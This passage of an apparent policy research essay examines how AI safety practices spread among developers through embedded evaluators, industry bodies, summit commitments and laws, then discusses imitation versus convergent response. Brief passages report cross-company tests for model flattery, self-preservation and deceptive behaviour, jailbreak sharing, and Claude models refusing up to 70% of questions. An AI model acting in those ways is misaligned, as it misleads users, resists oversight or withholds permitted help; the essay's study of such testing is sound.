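| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with staff it hasn't approved in advance |
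| Publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors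 but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had tied the programme to the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge. California sued OpenAI the same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI therefore seems to have copied what Anthropic promised more closely than what Anthropic did, and by November it had other reasons to let evaluators in.

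OpenAI staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Embedded evaluators could eventually help with the assurance problem, because they can see safeguards that a company hides from its rivals. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and what it publishes about each could give the other evidence to use instead of guesswork. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. The findings may also be hard to compare, because METR is assessing risk fairly broadly at Anthropic,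 while its first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run.

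## What do the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI pass between companies?

Developers can also exchange safety information without going through an evaluator, and two industry bodies exist partly for this purpose. The Partnership on AI is a broad nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, while the Frontier Model Forum is a small one run by the largest AI developers. DiMaggio and Powell expected associations like these to make their members more alike. But a body can publish a lot of guidance without changing anyone's conduct if the guidance only describes what its members already do.

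### Who belongs and who decides

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, the same month as their promises at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had the same six members two years later, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Partnership is older and much larger:

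| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2016 |
| Founders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft |
| Members | Six AI developers | About 100 companies, universities and civil society groups |
| Funding | Members' fees | Companies and charitable foundations |
| Board | Representatives of the member companies | People from both companies and nonprofits |
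| Main concerns | Weapons and advanced cyberattacks | A wide range, including fairness, jobs, media and safety |

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the Forum does not lobby. It counts a model as "frontier" if the model outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company roughly a year behind the leader could therefore still qualify.

The Forum's entry conditions were loose at first. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reports that the Forum invited companies that developed frontier models, were dedicated to making them safe, and would share research. By September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* listed more specific conditions. A member had to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, and show that its safety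 reviews could delay or suspend a release. It also had to support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

The Forum might lead a company to adopt some of these practices in order to join. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were already members in September 2024, before any of them had published a frontier safety framework, so the guidelines it required must have fallen well short of one.

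### From a Forum brief to members' frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports through July 2026. The first four reports, all from 2025, cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. The fifth, from February 2026, is about managing cyber risks.

The best document for tracing the Forum's influence is a brief from November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks, because half the members had not yet published a framework. The Forum recommended five components:

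- **Risk identification:** analyse how a model could contribute to severe harm, especially through weapons or cyberattacks.
- **Thresholds:** define the capabilities or risks that call for stronger safeguards, and explain the choice.
- **Assessments:** say how and when the company will test for them, for example after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities.
- **Mitigation:** describe the safeguards at each threshold, and restrict development and deployment if they aren't ready.
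- **Governance:** explain who makes sure that the company follows the framework, and how it will revise it.

The Forum drew the items on its list from the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and called the list a preliminary consensus among members. It noted that every existing framework already included the commitment to restrict development or deployment, the most demanding item on the list. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then, the brief mostly recorded what they had already done.

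The brief could have made more difference to Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They had three months until the Seoul deadline, and all three published frameworks in February 2025. Of the twenty companies that eventually joined the Seoul commitments, fifteen had no framework when the brief came out. These three were the only Forum members among them. The other twelve provide a rough comparison, and four of them had published a framework by March 2025.

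If membership made no difference, there would be a one in 13 chance (7/15 × 6/14 × 5/13) that all three members were among the seven companies that published. That isn't very unlikely. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also had far more staff and closer public scrutiny than most of the other twelve, so they might have met the deadline without the Forum's help.

Agreement among the Forum members' frameworks is also poor evidence that the Forum persuaded them, because it brings together the companies most likely to agree anyway. Williams and colleagues found a clause about competitors' or existing models in six companies' frameworks, and those companies are exactly the Forum's six members (counting Google DeepMind as Google). The November brief recommends no such clause. Members may have discussed the idea in private, copied it from one another's published policies, or arrived at it separately, since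 large companies with many competitors have similar reasons to want such a clause.

Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* claims a "key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks" for the Forum. "Pioneering" is hard to justify, because Anthropic published its policy more than a year before the Forum's first brief on the subject, which cites that policy and METR's early work. The Forum can more plausibly claim to have helped its members compare and refine an idea they already had.

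Even that work left large differences. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still measuring biological risk against three different baselines. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposed that developers agree on a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something more dangerous. Under this proposal, the Forum would build an early consensus, which official standards bodies would then turn into a standard. If all developers tested for the same skills, outsiders could compare them more easily.

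A formal standard could also reach companies outside the Forum, because a customer or government can require it in a contract. Meserole told Congress that the Forum was contributing to standards work, and cited a project at INCITS, a US standards organisation, on managing risks from frontier AI. If non-members adopt the resulting standard and its wording comes from the Forum, the Forum will have spread a practice beyond its founders, though it will still be hard to tell how much each member contributed.

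### How to tell influence from record-keeping

To show that the Forum changed a member's practice, we would need evidence that the member had planned to do something else. The best evidence would be an internal draft from before a Forum meeting, which we could compare with the policy the company published afterwards. Testimony from the people who wrote the policy would also help, especially if they had no reason to flatter the Forum.

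Public documents could provide weaker evidence. If the Forum recommended an unusual test that no member had used, and four members adopted it within a year while similar companies outside the Forum didn't, the recommendation would be the most likely explanation, though a consultant who worked for all four could have had the same effect. The November brief can't provide this kind of evidence because the Forum built it largely from existing frameworks.

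A consensus document is likely to leave out anything that one of the six competitors finds burdensome or strange, because all six have to accept the text. It can still bring the slowest member closer to the others, so researchers looking for the Forum's influence should focus on members that lacked a practice when the Forum recommended it.

### Jailbreaks, threats and grants

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, which also publishes guidance, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and dangerous capabilities. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped tell researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published.

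In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols (Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*). It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. According to the Forum, this information supported members' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum didn't say how many flaws members had shared or which company had changed what, so outsiders can't check that claim from this report.

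Companies can use this channel to share information that is too dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak. Under Anthropic's bug bounty rules, the person who finds a jailbreak can't warn a rival without permission, but Anthropic itself can now warn five rivals in confidence. If they respond by fixing their own models, Anthropic has influenced them, but this isn't the spread of a norm, because an engineer who blocks a newly reported jailbreak may have no opinion on whether companies ought to share them.

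Each member would prefer to receive more information than it gives, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company has withheld something. But the Forum has only six members, so the others would probably notice if one never contributed. The arrangement may be harder to sustain if the Forum carries out its plan to try sharing information with non-member companies.

The clearest example of sharing so far, on adversarial distillation, also protects members' revenue. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a model on the answers of a more powerful one, against the rules of the company that runs it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to share information that would help detect it. Meserole argued that distillation is also a safety problem, because the new model acquires the original's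 abilities without its safeguards. But companies have a strong commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their models cheaply, so this case is weak evidence of how willing members are to share information when doing so would hurt their business.

The dates again suggest that members acted before the Forum did. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about distillation and Google published a report that covered it. Anthropic published a post on the subject on 23 February, the same day as the Forum's brief. The three companies had evidently identified the problem by then, and the Forum gave them a place to work on it together.

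The rest of the Forum's output in 2026 was mostly technical. It published briefs on whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, on security for AI agents, on testing models in several languages, and on agents that use biological tools. Several of these topics were so new that few companies probably had settled practices, which makes them better places than safety frameworks to look for the Forum's influence, though it's too early to expect much in members' policies.

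The Forum also pays for outside research. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. Its AI Safety Fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, and the Forum announced new recipients in December 2025. The sum is small for companies of this size, but a good test can spread further than a recommendation. If several developers use the same grant-funded test, they share at least that practice, though they adopted it from the grant recipient and not from one another.

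### The Partnership's broader guidance

The Partnership on AI has tried to establish practices for many more organisations. Its ABOUT ML project, which began in 2019, aimed to make documenting machine learning systems routine. The project drew on earlier proposals, including model cards, and developed guidance on what to record at each stage of a system's life.

A second project grew out of the argument over OpenAI's decision about GPT-2, so in this case a company influenced the Partnership. The Partnership and OpenAI brought researchers together in early 2019 to discuss when to publish high-stakes work. In 2021 the Partnership issued six recommendations on responsible publication for individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals.

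In October 2023 the Partnership released guidance on deploying foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The recommendations varied with a model's capability and how the developer planned to release it. For the most capable models, the Partnership advised developers to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access. OpenAI had first released a model in stages more than four years earlier.

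All three projects therefore took up practices that at least one developer or research team had already tried. The Partnership could still have spread them to others, particularly smaller organisations without their own safety staff. But its guidance is voluntary, and OpenAI and Meta didn't need ABOUT ML to learn about model cards, since both drew on the original paper by Mitchell and colleagues.

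Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also favoured a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, and didn't expect the Partnership to support one.

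This testimony is useful because Access Now had been a member of the Partnership and chose to leave. It is less useful for judging the guidance on publication and foundation models, which came later. Access Now was also asking for more than shared documentation practices, since a company can fully document a facial recognition system and still sell it to the police.

The two bodies' memberships suit them to different work. Companies may discuss an unfixed jailbreak among the Forum's six members, but they are unlikely to do so in front of the Partnership's hundred organisations. The Partnership includes people who can object that a practice ignores the public, whereas the Forum's board consists of the companies themselves. If only the companies subject to a standard have approved it, it may spread quickly among them but persuade few others.

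### What companies can't safely agree on

US antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A joint decision to delay a product could worry a company's lawyers even if the reason is safety.

Official guidance on the subject has become thinner. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration, issued in 2000, in the last weeks of the previous administration without replacing them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had also withdrawn healthcare policy statements that protected certain kinds of information sharing, according to DLA Piper (2026). In February 2026 the two agencies asked the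 public whether they should write new guidance, and they later extended the deadline for replies to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security.

An article in Just Security argues that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security because the law is too unclear. It reports that employees of leading developers often give this explanation in private. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes similar fears inside the companies and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. An article in Lawfare suggests that the antitrust agencies could help without new legislation by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety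 research under the rule of reason.

The companies have an interest in arguing that legal risk keeps them from cooperating, since it is a more respectable reason than secrecy or rivalry. The Forum's members have shared jailbreaks while the law was unclear, though the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still called for clearer protections in its May brief on information sharing. Legal uncertainty probably prevents few such narrow exchanges between companies that can afford good lawyers, but it may deter smaller companies, and it matters more for promises to slow down.

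Another article in Lawfare examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for a coordinated pause. Under the proposal, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the problem and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing. There is little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because the main US law on coordination between companies requires proof of an agreement.

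This legal difference affects how we should interpret the dates in earlier sections. Companies that all wanted a costly safeguard might prefer to adopt it together, which would solve the assurance problem at once. If their lawyers object, one company can announce the safeguard publicly and hope that the others follow. The sequence would look like pure imitation, even though all the companies had wanted the safeguard from the start.

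### Absent companies and direct exchange

Companies can't use the Forum to warn developers that don't belong to it, which include xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers. Some of these are among the companies whose safeguards outsiders know least about. The Forum plans to try sharing information more widely, starting with other frontier AI companies. Chinese developers seem unlikely to be among the first, since members are using the same channel to detect Chinese competitors copying their models.

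Companies can also deal with each other directly. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed for the tests. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, invented facts, deceptive behaviour and conflicts between instructions.

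Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. The finding about GPT-4.1 was especially useful because OpenAI had released that model without a system card. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its test for invented facts, which kept their error rate low but made them less helpful.

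Each company learned what its rival tests for and how, in more detail than a system card usually gives. This could lead a company to copy a rival's test and add it to its own routine after seeing its model do badly. To show that this happened, we would need to find the test in the company's later system cards but not in its earlier ones. Improved behaviour alone would not be enough. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and reported less flattery and fewer invented facts, but it had been working on both problems before Anthropic tested its models.

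## How much of the convergence did governments cause?

Governments can reach developers that don't belong to an industry body, and they can ask all of them for the same thing by the same date. Between July 2023 and May 2024, officials made three such requests, none of which had legal force.

| Request | System card | Staged release | Bug bounty | Safety framework | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
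| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 7, then 8 more in September |
| UK request before the Bletchley summit, October 2023 | Yes | Suggested | A channel for reporting flaws | Yes | 7 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by February 2025 | 16, later 20 |

### The White House and Bletchley

The first companies to sign at the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2023, the White House announced a second group that included Cohere, IBM and Nvidia (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

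The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) cover only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then on the market. The companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model. They also promised either to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty.

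That choice helps explain the bounties that followed. Google and Microsoft already paid for reports of security flaws, so they could keep the promise by adding AI products to their programmes, without paying for jailbreaks. Both did so in October 2023, and Google said it was fulfilling its White House promise. This is good evidence that a government request changed what a company did. But the pledge can't explain OpenAI's bounty, which opened three months earlier.

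The companies also promised to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety standards. Four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum the same month, so an industry body that looks like the companies' own initiative was partly a response to the government.

Companies probably influenced governments too. In mid-2023, the White House asked companies to test whether models can copy themselves, which was an unusual concern for a government at the time. OpenAI had reported such a test in its GPT-4 system card that March.

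The companies intended these promises to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. Companies that signed therefore had reason to expect a law, and perhaps to hope that cooperating would give them more say in it. The prospect of a law made this a case of coercive isomorphism, even though nobody could have fined a company for refusing to sign.

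Before its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas. It then listed policies from the seven companies that had been first to sign the White House commitments. Its companion guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), explained what a good policy might contain.

The guide's first area was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, attaches safeguards to each one and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published only five weeks earlier, has the same design and nearly the same name. The guide also advised developers to deploy models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. This was the only support for staged release in any of the three requests.

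The British government said the guide listed what some companies already did and what researchers and campaigners had proposed, and that it wasn't telling anyone to adopt a particular combination. But it was asking six other companies about a practice that only Anthropic had formally adopted. OpenAI published its first framework that December. The British request, Anthropic's example or both could explain the timing.

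### What the companies promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen companies had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included companies based in the United Arab Emirates, France, South Korea and China.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

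The Seoul text also lists eight "current best practices", which are the eight White House commitments in the same order and often in the same words. In both texts, for example, companies promise to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The two host governments had evidently copied the American list and offered it to companies that had never signed the original. One of these companies, xAI, had therefore promised to report on its models more than a year before it released Grok 4 without a model card.

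### The February 2025 deadline

The French summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. If the deadline mattered, frameworks should cluster around those dates.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four frameworks in September 2024, and METR counted twelve the following March. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so at least seven of the twelve were announced between January and METR's count in March. At least five of those, from Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, came out in February. Of the eight frameworks added after the September count, the one not announced in 2025 is probably Naver's, which METR lists directly after Magic's.

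Nine companies published their first framework between June 2024 and December 2025, a period of 19 months. If each had picked a month at random, the chance of at least seven publishing in the three months around the deadline would have been about 1 in 15,000.

Ruling out chance isn't enough, because companies that copy each other can also publish close together. But copying takes time, since a company has to read its rival's framework, decide to write its own, draft it and get its executives to approve it. Companies that publish within days of each other can hardly be reacting to each other's publications. They are more like the people in Weber's example who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, each responding to the same outside event.

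Officials had also set the deadline about nine months earlier, so anyone could have predicted the cluster. This avoids Granovetter's objection that any list of dates can be made to look like a cascade in hindsight.

Adoption then stopped, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. If each new framework had put pressure on the companies without one, at least a few of the other eight signatories should have adopted one by then. A deadline explains the halt better, because it stops putting pressure on companies once it has passed and nobody has punished those who missed it.

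The deadline explains the timing of companies' frameworks better than it explains whether they published one at all. Of the sixteen original signatories, thirteen had no framework when they signed. Seven of those published one by March 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The public promise, which had a fixed date but no penalty, therefore worked for slightly more than half of the thirteen.

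The four late signatories are weaker evidence of the deadline's influence. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the summit (MLex, 2025), and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records their addition on 7 February. Only Nvidia published a framework soon after signing. Magic had published its framework the previous July, and MiniMax and 01.AI published none.

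All twelve companies with frameworks eventually signed the Seoul commitments, but this doesn't show that signing led them to publish. Four of them published before signing, and companies already willing to write a framework had less reason to refuse to sign. Some may also have signed because they didn't want to be missing from a list that included their rivals. The governments announced all sixteen names on the same day, so the public record can't show who persuaded whom.

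### From promises to laws

Several governments then made the practice compulsory for some developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and reducing them had become common requirements in Europe and the American states. The main measures are:

| Measure | Main duty | Developers covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
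| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; those who sign the Code write a safety framework | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", generally from 10²⁵ training operations | Code published in July 2025; duties from 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and at least $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |
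| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar to California, plus a compulsory outside evaluation | Large developers, with separate duties for evaluators | Approved by June 2026 |

The California date comes from Zhang and colleagues. CSIS gives January 2027, which appears to be a mistake. The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

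The EU's Code is voluntary in a limited sense, because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign it. Zhang and colleagues explain that a developer can sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or refuse and show in some other way that it does just as much.

It is less clear how many companies the American laws bind. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, CSIS found only three models above California's threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because many developers no longer disclose how much computing power they use.

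These laws came too late to explain most of the convergence. All twelve frameworks existed by March 2025, four months before the EU published its Code and six before California's governor signed SB 53. Some companies may have acted in anticipation, because the EU had already passed the AI Act in 2024, but the Act did not require them to publish in February 2025.

The laws may matter more for keeping frameworks in place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. SB 53 still allows a company it covers to weaken its framework in this way, but now requires the company to have one.

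### The accord of September 2026

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

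Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

The accord can't have caused the spread of the four older practices, but it may help spread outside evaluation. Even on outside evaluation, Amodei and Altman had already pledged more than the accord calls for.

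Congress may replace these arrangements. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would set nationwide requirements similar to the states' and block state laws on AI development for three years.

### Governments as a channel for imitation

Legislators had the companies' own frameworks to refer to when they wrote these laws. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Seoul commitments as inspired by the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found that proposals such as the EU's Code build indirectly on company frameworks, and also on older risk-management standards.

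The wording of the rules supports this. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the developer's model has not yet reached. Anthropic's 2023 policy already had such a tier, level 3. SB 53 requires developers to explain their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which most company frameworks already had.

An early adopter's example can therefore lead to a legal requirement. Suppose Amazon wrote its framework only because of the Seoul deadline, and governments wouldn't have set that deadline if Anthropic hadn't shown that a framework was possible. In that case, Amazon imitated Anthropic, even if nobody at Amazon read Anthropic's policy.

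This means the shares of credit can add up to more than 100%. Suppose the governments' deadline caused all seven frameworks that the original signatories published later, and there was a 40% chance that governments would not have asked for frameworks if no company had published one. The early adopters then also caused 2.8 of those seven on average (0.4 × 7).

The share of the convergence that governments caused is hard to estimate, partly because they drew on sources besides the companies. The British government consulted research institutes and campaigners as well as companies, and METR was already promoting the idea. The same experts advised several governments. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and then led a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the report that shaped SB 53. CSIS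 calls the result "coevolution" and doubts that the EU simply exported its rules.

### Healthy learning or self-regulation?

Governments arguably took a sensible approach to making rules for a new technology. In 2023, few officials knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so they let companies try things and then required what seemed to work. More ambitious proposals failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. The narrower laws at least cover companies that might never have adopted safety practices voluntarily, and most require developers to review their frameworks regularly.

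Critics can reply that the companies largely wrote their own rules. CSIS thinks the Seoul commitments probably reflect negotiations with AI companies in the weeks before the summit. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while state legislators were debating theirs, and CSIS ranks that proposal and the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the nine texts it compared. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators removed a similar requirement and protections for whistleblowers after fierce opposition.

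The critics' best evidence is that legislators adopted the companies' paperwork but left out their most demanding promise. Most companies with frameworks had said when they would halt a deployment, and every Seoul signatory had promised to hold back a model whose risks it couldn't control. An early version of the RAISE Act would have made that promise a legal duty, but New York dropped the provision. CSIS notes that when Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, no authority could have forced it to. Illinois's law is a partial exception because it kept compulsory outside evaluation.

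A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks has the same weaknesses as those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The law may also encourage vagueness, since a company that faces penalties for breaking its own policy has a reason to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though it gave other reasons and the timing may be a coincidence.

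## How can imitation be told from convergent response?

In Max Weber's example, people who put up their umbrellas when a shower begins are responding to the rain, not to one another. An observer who had only a list of who put up an umbrella and when might easily conclude that the first person had started a trend. To correct the mistake, the observer would need to know that it was raining or what people under shop awnings did. If they put up umbrellas too, they were probably copying, because they were already dry.

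The dates on which AI companies adopted safety practices don't by themselves show whether the companies copied one another or responded separately to the same new risk, law or deadline. Mizruchi and Fein warned that researchers often see copying in evidence that fits other explanations equally well. Anthropologists, economists and statisticians have each explained part of why imitation is hard to tell from a shared response.

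### Galton's problem

The anthropologist Edward Tylor, in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), compared marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. He concluded that as societies grow more complex, they tend to shift from tracing families through mothers to tracing them through fathers. The statistician Francis Galton, in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, objected that cultures might be alike because they had borrowed customs or had common ancestors. If a hundred cultures all took a custom from one neighbour, they would be closer to one piece of evidence for Tylor's theory than to a hundred.

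We can estimate how much information is lost in this way. If the average correlation between pairs of cases is d, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then n cases give about as much information about an average as n ÷ (1 + d(n − 1)) independent cases. Twelve companies with an average correlation of 0.5 therefore give less information than two independent ones (12 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.8).

Tylor assumed that cultures had developed their customs separately, but Galton suspected borrowing. With AI companies, we are more likely to assume borrowing and overlook separate development. Practices can also be similar because they share a source. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and METR's ideas appear in several companies' frameworks.

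Political scientists face the same problem when they study how laws spread. According to *Taking "Galton's problem" Seriously* (2006), they define diffusion as a process in which policy choices depend on one another. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion from convergence, in which policies become more alike. Twelve similar frameworks are an example of convergence, which is a good reason to look for diffusion but doesn't establish it. Gilardi also points out that researchers can study the abandonment of policies in the same way. For instance, they could ask whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta copied each other when they weakened their commitments to pause.

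### The reflection problem

*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, by the economist Charles Manski (1993), asks whether a researcher who observes a group can tell if its average behaviour influences its members. Manski called this the reflection problem. His lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares it to watching a person and his mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell, however often they watched, whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or both responded to something else.

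A simplified version of Manski's model shows why. Suppose that y is a score for how demanding a company's safety policy is, r is the danger from its models, and m is the average score in the industry:

y = βm + γr

Here β measures how strongly companies follow their peers, and γ measures how strongly they respond to danger. If every company faces the same danger, they all end up with the same score, so y = m = γr ÷ (1 − β).

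Now suppose the danger is 10 and every company scores 10. Perhaps nobody copies, so β = 0 and γ = 1, or companies give equal weight to their peers and the danger, so β and γ are both 0.5. The second case also gives a score of 10 (0.5 × 10 ÷ 0.5), as does any other β below 1 if γ = 1 − β.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to improve the policies. Suppose a campaign persuaded every company to add one point to its score, apart from any copying. If nobody copies, the average rises by one point. If β is 0.5, it rises by two, because each company also responds to the others' improvements.

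If companies face different dangers, the differences between their scores can reveal γ. But the companies may also share a baseline level of caution, and a high average score could come from either shared caution or copying. In a 1991 version of the paper, Manski worked out when a researcher can tell the two apart. In the simplest case, she needs several groups with different average dangers, danger must also vary within each group, and the groups mustn't differ in relevant ways that she can't measure. Frontier developers don't meet these conditions because they are only one group.

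Manski also found that a researcher who doesn't already know whom people compare themselves with can't work it out from their behaviour. Cohere, for example, might compare itself with OpenAI, or with other companies that sell software to banks. If we guess the wrong group, we could miss real influence or find influence that doesn't exist.

### Influence or similarity?

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) opens with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? The paper lists six reasons why Ian might jump if his friend Joey did. For example, Joey might inspire him, they might have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or the bridge might be collapsing, making it safer to jump than to stay.

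Imitation is hardest to tell from convergent response when those who act alike share a trait that nobody has recorded. Suppose Ian and Joey became friends through a love of roller coasters, which came from a taste for thrills. If Joey jumps off a bridge, he probably likes thrills, so his friend Ian probably does too. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's, even if Ian never hears about it. Researchers call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. AI companies may show it too, since people who worry about catastrophic risks tend to know each other and may move between companies that share their concerns.

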